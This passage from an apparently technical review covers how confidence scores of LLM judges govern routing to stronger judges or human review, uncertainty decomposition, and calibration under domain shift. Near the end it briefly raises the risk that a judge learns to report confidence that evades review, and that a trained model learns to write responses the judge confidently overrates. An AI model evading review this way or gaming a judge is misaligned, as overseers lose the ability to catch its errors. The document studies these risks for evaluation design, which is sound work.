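Some of the gain doesn't come from the search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA this raised coverage from 5% to 57%, about three quarters of the way to the 74% reached with real results. The prompt tells the judge to rely on the search results and to use its best judgment if they are inconclusive. These instructions may make the judge more sceptical of wrong answers. Just asking the judge to check its first verdict raised coverage only to 7%.

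The correction in the last column accounts for how the team chooses the two thresholds. With 1,000 calibration cases, there are up to a million pairs of thresholds, and the system uses the pair with the highest coverage among those whose upper bound is within the limit. The bound is valid for any pair fixed in advance, but not for one chosen by this search. Dividing δ by the number of pairs restores the guarantee, but removes almost all the coverage on NQ-Open and more than half on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues point out that this correction is very cautious, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases.

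They prefer the uncorrected thresholds because the average error rate stayed within the limit in every configuration they tested. That is encouraging, but the guarantee is about how often a calibration sample leads to a bad threshold, and they don't report how many of the 100 random splits exceeded the limit. The averages and spread they describe suggest that between about 2% and 16% of splits may have done so on HotpotQA. Calibrating the two thresholds in sequence, as Jung and colleagues do for a cascade, would give a valid guarantee with a much smaller correction. But verdicts from memory would then have to meet the limit on their own, which could also reduce coverage.

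The labels behind this guarantee came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with reference answers, so the guarantee does not directly concern agreement with people. Coverage depends heavily on the choice of labels. With a 15% limit, Qwen3-14B accepted 56% of verdicts on NQ-Open when Qwen2.5-7B supplied the labels, but none when the labels required an exact match with a reference.

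Search results also change after calibration. Badshah and colleagues repeated the searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later and found that more than half of the pages in the combined top-three lists appeared only once. When they kept the old thresholds, the average error rate stayed within every limit they tried, and coverage changed by at most six percentage points.

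## Which kind of uncertainty should trigger a second opinion?

A stronger judge can help when the first judge's uncertainty is epistemic, because it may have information the first one lacks. When the uncertainty is aleatoric, people themselves disagree, and the right output may be a tie or an estimate of how their opinions are split.

Suppose a judge makes two comparisons, and in each it gives both responses a 50% chance of being better. In the first, the responses explain a tax rule that the judge doesn't know, and 95% of experts prefer response A. In the second, the responses are poems, and experts split evenly.

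| | Tax rule | Poems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for A | 50% | 50% |
| Experts who prefer A | 95% | 50% |
| Judge's agreement with a random expert, if it guesses | 50% | 50% |
| Best possible judge's agreement with a random expert | 95% | 50% |
| Most a second judge can gain | 45 points | nothing |
| Best output | A | a tie, or "50% prefer A" |

A confidence threshold sends either both of these comparisons to the stronger judge or neither. Sending the poems wastes a call, and if the stronger judge confidently names a winner, it can also mislead readers into thinking the experts agreed. This is why Xu and colleagues' router considers only how unfamiliar a pair is.

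### Learning how far to trust the judge

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. The judge predicts how a pool of experts would split across the possible labels, for example 70% for A and 30% for B. A small regression then learns how much weight to give that prediction on each item.

The true division of opinion, $p_x$, is unknown, so the method describes it with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible division. Its parameters are

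$$\alpha_x=\lambda_x\hat q_x+c_x,$$

where $\hat q_x$ is the judge's prediction, $c_x$ counts the expert labels collected so far for each option, and $\lambda_x$ is the trust in the judge. Trust is measured in labels. If it is 5, the judge's prediction counts as much as five expert labels. The best estimate of the division, $m_x$, is $\alpha_x$ divided by the total evidence, $\alpha_{0,x}=\lambda_x+n_x$, where $n_x$ is the number of labels.

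The regression sets the logarithm of trust to a weighted sum of the item's features. These include the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes when the prompt is reworded, the number of labels, and how similar the item is to those already labeled. Lail chooses the weights that make the existing labels most probable. Trust falls for types of items on which the split among experts often differs greatly from the split the judge predicted.

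Lail says that the method needs no new data, but a team that has only one label per item can't fit the regression without collecting more. When an item has one label, the model's probability for that label is the judge's prediction, whatever the level of trust, so the item provides no information about trust.

### Why entropy adds the two kinds together

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. Before an expert gives one more label, *y*, the uncertainty about it is the entropy of the best estimate, $H(m_x)$. If the true division were known, the remaining uncertainty would be $H(p_x)$. The average difference between the two is, by definition, the mutual information between the new label and the true division, so

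$$H(m_x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E[H(p_x)\mid c_x]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(y;p_x\mid c_x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term is what one more label should reveal about the pool. The aleatoric term has an exact formula,

$$\sum_j m_{x,j}\,\bigl[\psi(\alpha_{0,x}+1)-\psi(\alpha_{x,j}+1)\bigr],$$

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function in numerical software. Subtracting this from $H(m_x)$ gives the epistemic term, with no further calls to the judge.

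Suppose trust is 2 for both the tax rule and the poems. The table shows the results, in natural-log units, before any labels and after 18 experts have labelled each comparison.

| Comparison | Labels for A and B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | none | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Poems | 9 and 9 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| Tax rule | 17 and 1 | 0.325 | 0.302 | 0.023 |

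Total uncertainty about the poems is the same before and after the labels, so a rule based on entropy would keep triggering requests for more labels. But epistemic uncertainty has fallen by almost 90%, because there is little left to learn about how expert opinion is split.

But before any labels arrive, the model can't distinguish the tax rule from the poems either. It would send the tax rule for a second opinion first only if the features showed that the judge's predictions are less reliable on tax questions than on poetry.

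### Dice with known odds

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice whose true odds are known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die and predicted how 100 rolls would fall. The descriptions ranged from no information to almost complete information. Between 0 and 10 actual rolls stood in for expert labels, and the entropy of the true odds stood in for disagreement among experts.

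Each estimate mostly tracked the quantity it was meant to measure. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with true disagreement and −0.12 with the error in the estimated odds. The epistemic estimate's correlations with the same two quantities were 0.08 and 0.66. As more rolls became available, the average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892.

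This was an easy test because the regression included the type of description as a feature, which nearly gives away how much information the judge has. Teams rarely have such a feature for real cases. Even with it, the epistemic estimate tracked error only somewhat better than total entropy did (0.66 against 0.57).

The judge's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its error. Error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, and it can range from 0 to 2.

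| Description of the die | Judge's average error | Stated confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak: says that the die is weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The paper gives two different error values for the directional descriptions. It also describes confidence as calibrated when the judge is given nearly complete information, but the table shows a confidence of 14.8 for almost perfect predictions. The judge may have interpreted the confidence question differently for different descriptions. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a correlation of 0.22), and choosing the least confident cases for more labels worked no better than choosing cases at random.

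Lail also let the judge see the rolls and revise its own prediction. The paper says the Dirichlet update did better, but it reports a slightly higher error for the update (0.262) than for the judge (0.258). Showing the judge the labels may therefore improve the prediction just as much, although it doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Sentence pairs labelled by 100 people

The test on real disagreement used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The method received between 0 and 10 of these labels per pair, and Lail set aside half of all the labels for scoring. Lail then used each rule to choose 311 pairs, a tenth of the set, to receive more labels. The table shows how much error those labels removed in total.

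| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty (mutual information) | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Lail emphasises that the epistemic rule removed 83% more error than entropy, though entropy did no better than random selection here. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as the epistemic rule (a difference of 0.7, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 7.1). Lail's planned main rule was the value of one more label, and its advantage over entropy was inconclusive. The result for mutual information is exploratory. The improvement of 15.0 units over 311 pairs is about 0.05 per pair, compared with an average error of 0.458 in the judge's own predictions.

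Counting labels worked so well because the fitted trust was almost the same for every pair, at about five labels. Unless experts are nearly unanimous, the epistemic term for *K* options is roughly

$$I\approx\frac{K-1}{2(\lambda+n+1)}.$$

With constant trust, this depends almost entirely on *n*, the number of labels, so the epistemic rule also mostly picked the pairs with the fewest labels.

This matters for routing because a new case usually has no expert labels, so the routing decision depends entirely on trust. The ChaosNLI experiment didn't test whether the regression can learn trust that varies usefully between cases. Lail acknowledges this and says that no public dataset has both the necessary variation and enough labels per item.

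Lail's simulations suggest that such variation would have to come from outside the judge. In one, the judge's accuracy varied between items but its stated confidence carried no information. Using only features supplied by the judge, the method beat entropy by 3.6 percentage points of the achievable error reduction. Adding a moderately reliable measure of familiarity from outside the judge raised this advantage to 23.5 points. The sizes depend on how Lail built the simulation, but it is plausible that a judge can't supply the missing information itself when its confidence doesn't reflect its accuracy.

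### People disagree more about the cases judges leave out

Jung and colleagues tested whether their cascade abstains on cases that people also find hard to decide. They collected three to five human preferences for each of 600 ChatArena comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators chose the more popular response in the cases the cascade accepted, compared with 81.5% in those it left undecided. The two groups did not differ significantly in how similar the paired responses were in length or wording.

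So a stronger judge would help less on these cases than the low confidence suggests. If the standard is one person's preference, even a perfect judge would agree with it at most about 81.5% of the time. The real limit is probably lower, because with three people voting, the more popular response would get 75% of the votes on average even if they all chose at random.

Some of the undecided cases could still benefit from a second opinion, because at least a quarter of them lean one way, allowing for some sampling error. With an average of 81.5%, at most about three quarters can be even splits, and only if people were unanimous on all the rest.

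Three judges had already declined to decide these cases, so passing them to a single person would be a poor next step, because one person's preference can't show whether a case is contested. A team could ask several people about just the cases that matter most, and use their answers to decide whether to record a winner or a tie.

A judge that seeks a second opinion only when its confidence is low will miss some contested cases. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a language model given an ambiguous question can settle on one interpretation and answer confidently. Its repeated answers then agree, and its uncertainty score is lower than for questions it gets wrong. A judge that did the same with vague grading criteria would never seek a second opinion on the case. Simulated Annotators may be less prone to this, since Jung and colleagues designed the method to imitate people with different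 preferences.

### Can the two kinds be separated at all?

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that a model's predicted distribution can't reveal which kind of uncertainty it reflects. They write the total uncertainty as

$$-\sum_j p^*_j\log p_j=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p),$$

where $p$ is the model's prediction and $p^*$ is the true distribution. The first term on the right is aleatoric. The second is epistemic and measures how far the prediction is from the truth. For the poems, the terms are 0.69 and 0. For the tax rule, they are 0.20 and 0.49. The judge's prediction is 50/50 both times, so any score calculated from that prediction alone must be the same for both.

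They also tested several uncertainty measures on six open models. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer, the measures ranked cases by epistemic error fairly well, scoring between 0.65 and 0.91 on a scale like AUROC. On two sets of questions with several valid answers, they scored 0.49 to 0.65 on the first and 0.56 to 0.67 on the second. The score for disagreement among three different models fell from at least 0.85 on TriviaQA to about 0.5 on the first of these sets. A split panel of judges is therefore weak evidence that a stronger judge would help.

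These results may overstate the problem for judges. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the topic. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle, they got 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that always answers "oxygen" has a large epistemic error by this measure, even though its answer is right. For a judge, the share of experts who prefer each response is a more meaningful target. The proof doesn't depend on how the true distribution is estimated.

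Two other papers question the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that the standard formulas for image classifiers gave aleatoric and epistemic estimates with rank correlations of at least 0.78, so the two estimates mostly measured the same thing. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the definitions conflict and that the boundary between the two kinds moves when a model can ask questions. For example, if a judge doesn't know whether a user wants a short answer or a thorough one, the uncertainty can't be reduced using the prompt alone, but it disappears once the user explains.

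Neither paper rules out a useful separation between the two kinds of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.15 by pairing an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a separate measure of distance from the training data. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the distinction helps when choosing which cases to label, which is how Lail uses it.

The proof also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the prediction. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft et al., 2026) trains one part of a model to predict how much annotators disagree and another to predict the model's error. This greatly reduces the correlation between the two estimates. But the error used for training is the difference between the model's probability and a single correct label. If people split 60/40 and the model correctly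 predicts 60%, the error is still 0.4, so the supposedly epistemic estimate includes some of the disagreement among people.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) takes a more direct approach, comparing a small model with a much larger one to identify uncertainty that a better model would remove. That is close to what a team needs to know when deciding which judgments to send for a second opinion. But the larger model's confidence isn't enough by itself, because the model may be confident in a wrong answer or in one side of a real dispute.

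Several labels per case offer firmer evidence. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) shows that they make it possible to separate the kinds of uncertainty with mathematical guarantees, which hold on average over the cases that receive the same prediction. Suppose two experts label each of a judge's 50/50 cases. They will agree on half of the cases if all are like the poems, and on 90.5% if all are like the tax rule. Agreement on 70% would fit a roughly equal mixture.

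Before paying for a router, a team could run this check on 100 low-confidence cases, which would give a standard error of about five percentage points. Because the check would not show which cases to send to the stronger judge, the team could also have that judge decide the same 100 cases and see where it agrees with the experts more often than the first judge does.

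## Does the signal survive a change of domain?

The material a judge evaluates may change after a team sets its confidence threshold. Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two separate problems this can cause. First, the judge may stay confident on unfamiliar material, so nothing marks the new cases as risky. Second, the threshold or calibration map (a rule that converts stated confidence into a corrected probability) may no longer fit. For example, if a judge's confidence falls from 90% to 80% but its accuracy falls to 55%, the old threshold is no longer reliable, even though the judge has become less confident.

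### How a threshold for 10% errors can let through 25%

Suppose a judge reports either high or low confidence, and a team accepts only the high-confidence verdicts. In both the old and new domains, the judge reports high confidence for 75% of its correct verdicts and 25% of its wrong ones. The domains differ only in the judge's accuracy, which is 75% in the old domain and 50% in the new one.

| | Old domain | New domain |
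|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Correct verdicts, accepted | 900 of 1,200 | 600 of 800 |
| Wrong verdicts, accepted | 100 of 400 | 200 of 800 |
| Errors among accepted verdicts | 10% | 25% |
| Share of cases accepted | 62.5% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ECE, with probabilities from the old domain | 0 | 0.20 |

Confidence separates right from wrong verdicts equally well in the old and new domains, so AUROC stays the same. But high confidence meant a 90% chance of being right in the old domain and means a 75% chance in the new one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar point about correcting a judge's average scores. Even if the judge accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones at the same rates in both datasets, the chance that a given verdict is right depends on how common right answers are.

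Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIFT-JEV* that thresholds failed in this way on real data. They used small Qwen models that, like JEV, return a probability for each option. They used fixed-sequence testing to set thresholds for a 10% error rate on six tasks, including news topics and sentiment, then applied the thresholds to nine changed test sets with three training runs each.

For Qwen3-0.6B, a threshold on the highest option probability let through 16.0% errors on average and exceeded the 10% limit in 15 of the 27 tests. A threshold on a learned score, which also used the margin between the top two options and the number of options, let through 6.4% errors on average and exceeded the limit in 5 tests. Both scores ranked errors about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.75, so AUROC did not indicate which threshold would fail.

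Saeed and colleagues suggest that a threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. A judge that always compares two responses would avoid this problem, but one that alternates between comparisons and ten-point grades might not. The difference was also smaller for Qwen3-4B, where one score exceeded the limit in 5 tests and the other in 3.

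### What each study changed

Results on out-of-distribution material are hard to compare because the material can involve a new topic, a new language or an entirely different task. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tests a reward model on inputs that were translated or corrupted with random words. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) changes the mixture of answers that judges see and, in a separate test, the task.

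| Study | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Topic: the Paris Olympics | The four models that wrote the responses |
| Xu and colleagues | Benchmark, including prompts, responses and labels | Choosing the better of two responses |
| LeVine and colleagues | Language, or share of random words | The underlying summaries and human labels |
| Jung and colleagues | The models being judged | Platform, judges and type of label |
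| Radharapu and colleagues | Benchmark | Judges and several kinds of task |
| Afrin and Shihab | Task and the rule for marking answers correct | Judge, prompt and the model that wrote the answers |
| Shihab and Afrin | Mixture of answers, or task | Judge and scoring method |
| Saeed and colleagues | Topic, frequency of each label, or list of options | Model and prompt format |

ConfiLM's gain on the Olympic questions, for example, says little about how it would judge responses from a model it never saw in training.

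### Does confidence fall on unfamiliar material?

An evaluator's confidence often falls when the domain changes, but by less than its accuracy does. LeVine and colleagues tested a small reward model on pairs of English summaries, then on the same summaries in French, Spanish and German. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% and raised expected calibration error from 0.145 to 0.200. Translating only the source texts had little effect on accuracy and slightly improved calibration.

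They then replaced, added or deleted words at random. With a little corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavy corruption, confidence fell further, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. This improvement is not very impressive, because a model comparing two gibberish summaries is well calibrated if it is right half the time and reports about 50% confidence. The model was overconfident on the translated summaries, which resemble the material a team is likely to meet.

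Qwen3-0.6B showed the same pattern before any fine-tuning. Its accuracy was 73.3% on familiar tasks and 18.4% on Banking77, where it had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) implies that its mean confidence fell only from about 91% to 66%.

Directly measuring how far an input is from familiar material may not find the errors either. Saeed and colleagues measured the distance between each input's hidden state and a set of familiar ones. Used alone, this distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some distant inputs were easy, and the models gave wrong answers with high confidence to some knowledge questions that looked familiar.

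This seems to conflict with the results from Xu and colleagues' router, which successfully uses distance from the training data and measures higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution benchmarks. Their distance measure comes from a network trained on the judging task itself, which may make it more informative. Their test also scores the router on finding cases where a stronger judge does better, which is different from finding every error.

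### A change in the models being judged

Jung and colleagues tested whether their guarantee of agreement with people holds when the responses come from new models. They split ChatArena's comparisons into two groups that shared no judged models, calibrated the cascade on one group and tested it on the other. Over 1,000 runs, the cascade met its target more than 90% of the time at every level from 70% to 90% agreement. At the 85% target, it succeeded in 91.0% of runs, and coverage was 55.4%, down from 63.2% in the ordinary test.

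The shift is mild because the users, the platform, the judges and the way people gave their preferences all stayed the same. The models were split at random, so neither group was systematically newer or stronger. In practice, a team calibrates on existing models and then evaluates a better one, whose mistakes may be harder to spot. Calibrating on the oldest models in ChatArena and testing on the newest would have been more demanding.

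The success rate also doesn't show how far the failed runs fell below the target. At the 85% target, average agreement was 85.2%, just 0.2 points higher. If the successful runs exceeded the target by one point on average, the other 9% must have missed it by almost eight points on average. Alternatively, agreement may have barely varied between runs, which would be surprising with calibration sets of 500 cases. Jung and colleagues do not report the spread for this test.

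### The linear probe on unseen benchmarks

Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on the PPE dataset and then applied them unchanged to JudgeBench and RewardBench. The table shows the average ECE of the six main judges.

| Method | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.162 | 0.040 |
| Agreement, ten samples | 0.217 | 0.087 |
| Majority vote, ten samples | 0.190 | 0.082 |
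| Linear probe | 0.085 | 0.129 |

The probe was the best-calibrated method for all six judges on JudgeBench, though its error was larger than on PPE (0.042 on objective tasks and 0.066 on preferences). On RewardBench, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than the probe for all six. The probe's worst result was with GPT-OSS-20B, one of two additional judges. That judge's ECE on RewardBench was 0.192 with the probe and 0.019 with verbalised confidence.

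Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe as conservative. It gives high confidence to fewer verdicts, but those verdicts are more often right. They argue that this suits medical, legal and financial uses, where accepting a wrong verdict has serious consequences. They think verbalised confidence looks good on RewardBench because the judges are right so often that overconfidence does little harm.

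But a probe may be underconfident in a new domain only because its training material was hard. If a judge is right on 75% of the training cases and 92% of the new ones, a probe that keeps predicting about 75% will be underconfident. On material harder than PPE, the same probe would be overconfident, so a team shouldn't rely on it to be underconfident in every new domain.

### The audit of transferred calibration

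Afrin and Shihab made the most systematic test of whether calibration transfers. They correct a judge's stated probability that an answer is right with a one-dimensional map, which uses the stated number *s* and nothing else about the case. The two main maps are temperature scaling and Platt scaling:

$$g_T(s)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right),\qquad g_{a,b}(s)=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(s)+b\bigr)$$

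Here logit(*s*) is the log-odds of *s*, and σ is its inverse. With *T* = 2, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75, while 0.5 stays the same. Platt scaling can also move all the probabilities up or down through *b*, so it can learn how often answers in the original domain are right. This helps in that domain but can make the probabilities less accurate in others.

The audit has 40 answers in each of its eight domains. For every ordered pair of domains, the researchers fit a map on 24 answers from the first and test it on 24 from the second. The other 16 answers from the second domain serve as a small labelled sample. Testing eight small judges on all 56 pairs gives 448 transfers. Four newer open judges add 224, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds 56, and repeating the main experiment with answers from another model adds 448, for a total of 1,176. These transfers reuse the same few hundred answers, so they provide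 much less evidence than 1,176 independent tests would.

**Ranking.** The eight main judges had an average AUROC of only 0.611. A strictly increasing map can't change AUROC within a domain, but the ranking may still not survive a move to another domain. AUROC differed between the old and new domains by 0.117 on average. With so few answers per domain, sampling noise alone could produce differences of that size, so the audit can't show whether the ranking transfers.

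**Probabilities.** The next table gives the main results. The Brier scores follow from the published average of 0.414 and the published changes. The comparison in the last row isn't in the paper.

| Map | Labels from the new domain | Brier score | Transfers with a worse Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | |
| Platt, from one other domain | 0 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, from one other domain | 0 | 0.267 | 13% |
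| Temperature, from all seven other domains | 0 | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt, from the new domain | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature, from the new domain | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |
| Always report 50% | 0 | 0.250 | |

Afrin and Shihab conclude that the best use of 16 labels is to fit a temperature in the new domain. But for these judges, the adjusted probabilities are barely better than reporting 50% every time. Most of the improvement comes from moving extreme probabilities closer to 50%.

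Results from the stronger judges make a better case for collecting labels in the new domain. For the four newer open models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain worsened the average Brier score from 0.299 to 0.317, while using 16 labels from the new domain improved it to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, scaling fitted on another domain worsened the score from 0.232 to 0.284, while using the 16 labels improved it to 0.180. Part of the gain from the 16 labels may come just from learning how often answers in the new domain are right.

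A strictly increasing map can greatly change which answers a team accepts, but only if the acceptance threshold stays fixed. The researchers accepted answers with a probability of at least 0.5 and assigned a penalty of 0.5 to each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the reported penalty per case from 0.507 to 0.728.

The cost figure is doubtful. A threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong acceptance costs 1. At 37% coverage, abstentions add 0.315 to the average cost per case, so the average would be only 0.685 even if every accepted answer were wrong. The fall in coverage still shows that using a map from another domain can greatly change how many answers a fixed threshold accepts.

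### Why a gap in accuracy is a poor warning

A team might expect calibration to transfer when the judged answers are about as accurate in both domains. Afrin and Shihab show what the gap in accuracy can establish. If a map is calibrated in the old domain, its calibration error in the new one is at least

$$|\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}|-|\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}}|,$$

where π is accuracy and μ is the average corrected probability. In the two-level example at the start of this section, accuracy falls by 25 points and average confidence by only 5, so the calibration error must be at least 0.20. A large gap is harmless if confidence moves with it.

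A zero gap between the average reported probability and the share of correct answers doesn't rule out failure. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half a 75% chance, and is calibrated in the old domain. In the new domain it reports the same probabilities, but the answers given 25% are right 75% of the time, and those given 75% are right 25% of the time. The average reported probability and the share of correct answers are both 50% in each domain, but every probability in the new one is off by 50 points.

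In the audit too, the gap only weakly predicted the change in Brier score after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled answers was a more consistent predictor. Both signals need labels from the new domain, so a team that can measure the gap could use the same labels to recalibrate.

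The inequality also gives a statistical test that rejects a map when its error must exceed a limit. The test made no false rejections in simulations, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the maps that were bad enough to reject.

### Reweighting the old cases

When labels are scarce, a team can give more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. If a kind of case makes up 10% of the old material and 30% of the new, each old example of it counts three times. This gives the right answer on average if the old data contains every kind of case found in the new data and similar cases are equally likely to be right in both. The method needs cases from the new domain but no labels for them.

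Reweighting works when the researcher builds the shift to meet these conditions. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, as good as using the true weights. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) also reports improved coverage with the easier questions from one dataset placed in the calibration set and the harder ones in the test set.

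In the audit, reweighting did not change the result when the domain shifted from one real task to another (0.362 with and without it). A simple classifier could usually separate the old domain's questions from the new ones perfectly, so no old cases were similar enough to the new ones to justify extra weight.

Shihab and Afrin tried a more cautious version that allows for error in the estimated weights. It returns "correct", "incorrect" or both, and it effectively abstains when it returns both. They aimed to include the right label 90% of the time. Across 336 transfers between tasks, the method raised the average rate of including the right label from 88.2% to 96.2% and cut the number of transfers that missed this target from 128 to 48.

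But reweighting raised coverage largely by abstaining, that is, by returning both labels. The average set contained 1.87 labels, so only about 13% of cases got a single label. A set with both labels always includes the correct one, so nearly all the misses, which were 3.8% of all cases, fell within that 13%. About 29% of the single-label verdicts were therefore wrong, roughly the same as the 30% without reweighting. These estimates assume that the method almost never returned an empty set. The higher coverage is therefore of little help to a team that acts only on single labels.

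Estimating the weights can also leave a result too uncertain to act on. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) required both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. Its method certified 583 of 1,024 simulated settings when it was given the true weights, and 8 when it had to estimate them. It did not certify a move from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to NewsQA, which uses news articles.

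### Watching the acceptance rate

A change in the share of verdicts above the threshold is a warning sign, and detecting it requires no labels. In the two-level example, the share falls from 62.5% to 50%. With 200 new cases, that drop would be more than three standard errors, so a team would probably notice it.

None of these studies tests the acceptance rate as an alarm. The closest evidence is from Saeed and colleagues, who compared how often a model chose each label in a window of 50 cases with its earlier rates. This method detected 95–99% of changes in label frequency, which monitors based on confidence or hidden states missed. But those changes did not reduce accuracy, so the alarm showed that the material had changed, not that the threshold had failed.

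Errors can also multiply without any change in the acceptance rate or the distribution of scores, as in the example with reversed probabilities. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled new cases without further assumptions.

### How many fresh labels does a team need?

The number of labels needed depends on what they are for. Sixteen may be enough to fit a rough calibration map, but showing with 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 10% takes at least 22 accepted cases with no disagreements.

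Checking an existing threshold takes fewer labels than setting a new one. Suppose a team labels 50 randomly chosen accepted verdicts from the new domain and stops using the threshold if 10 or more are wrong. If the error rate has risen from 10% to 25%, the team will stop using the threshold about 84% of the time. If the rate is still 10%, they will stop unnecessarily about 2% of the time. Detecting smaller increases takes more labels.

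If the check fails, the team can look for a stricter threshold that passes, but one may not exist. On Banking77 and a set of financial tweets, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong on 30–60% of even its most confident 5% of decisions. A team without labels from the new domain could apply the strictest threshold from several old ones. Saeed and colleagues tried this with two groups of tasks, and the error rate exceeded 10% in only 3 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 2 for the larger one, but the larger model's coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. They found this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new data.

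## What goes wrong when confidence controls the system?

When a confidence score decides which verdicts are reviewed, reviewers never see the judge's confident mistakes. Training can also distort the score. A judge may learn to report confidence scores that avoid review, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn to write responses that the judge overrates with high confidence.

### Errors that nobody checks

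The unreviewed error rate is the share of all cases in which the judge is wrong but confident enough to skip review. For a threshold τ,

$$U=P(\text{wrong and }c\ge\tau)=\text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk}.$$

If the stronger judge is wrong on a share $e_2$ of the cases it receives, the whole system has an error rate of

$$E=U+(1-\text{coverage})\,e_2.$$

A better second judge lowers $e_2$ but leaves $U$ unchanged. With the same threshold, even a perfect second judge or a panel of experts can't bring the system's error rate below $U$.

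In Xie and colleagues' study, a confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts at least 84% of GPT-4o's Olympic verdicts without review, and 31.6% of those are wrong. At least 26.5% of all the verdicts are therefore errors that even a perfect reviewer would not catch, because they are never reviewed. Lowering that share would take a stricter threshold, a more accurate first judge or a confidence score that better separates wrong verdicts from correct ones.

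Reviewers' corrections are also an unrepresentative sample of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge prefers the longer answer with 95% confidence whenever the lengths differ greatly. Those cases never reach a reviewer, so the corrections don't include them. If the team retrains the judge on its corrections, the judge gets better at the doubtful cases but keeps its bias towards length.

### When familiar writing looks certain

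A judge may be confident for reasons unrelated to accuracy. On MT-Bench, Xie and colleagues had six general models grade Llama2-7B's answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Llama2-70B, a larger model from the same family, had a mean confidence of 0.953, while the other five judges averaged 0.594. It also gave higher grades, with a mean of 7.875 compared with 6.173 for the others.

The two explanations for Llama2-70B's confident comparisons also apply here. It may favour answers from a model that shares its training text and habits of phrasing, as Xie and colleagues suspect, or it may be confident about everything. It had the highest confidence of the six judges on both benchmarks, in both grading and comparing, with means from 0.908 to 0.960. But Llama2 models wrote all the responses, so these figures fit both explanations. The high grades don't show which is right either, because some judges grade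 more generously than others. Llama3-70B gave the second-highest mean grade, 7.250, with an unremarkable confidence of 0.644.

To separate the explanations, Llama2-70B and Qwen2-72B could each grade answers from both Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B. If familiarity matters, Llama2-70B's confidence relative to Qwen2-72B's should be higher on Llama2-7B's answers than on Qwen2-7B's.

Either explanation is a problem for a confidence threshold. Llama2-70B's mean confidence of 0.953 implies that at least 76% of its grades had a confidence of 0.8 or more, compared with at most 52% for GPT-4o, whose mean was 0.417. A developer that uses its own large model to grade its small ones therefore risks inflated grades that get little review.

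### Why a judge might learn to overstate its confidence

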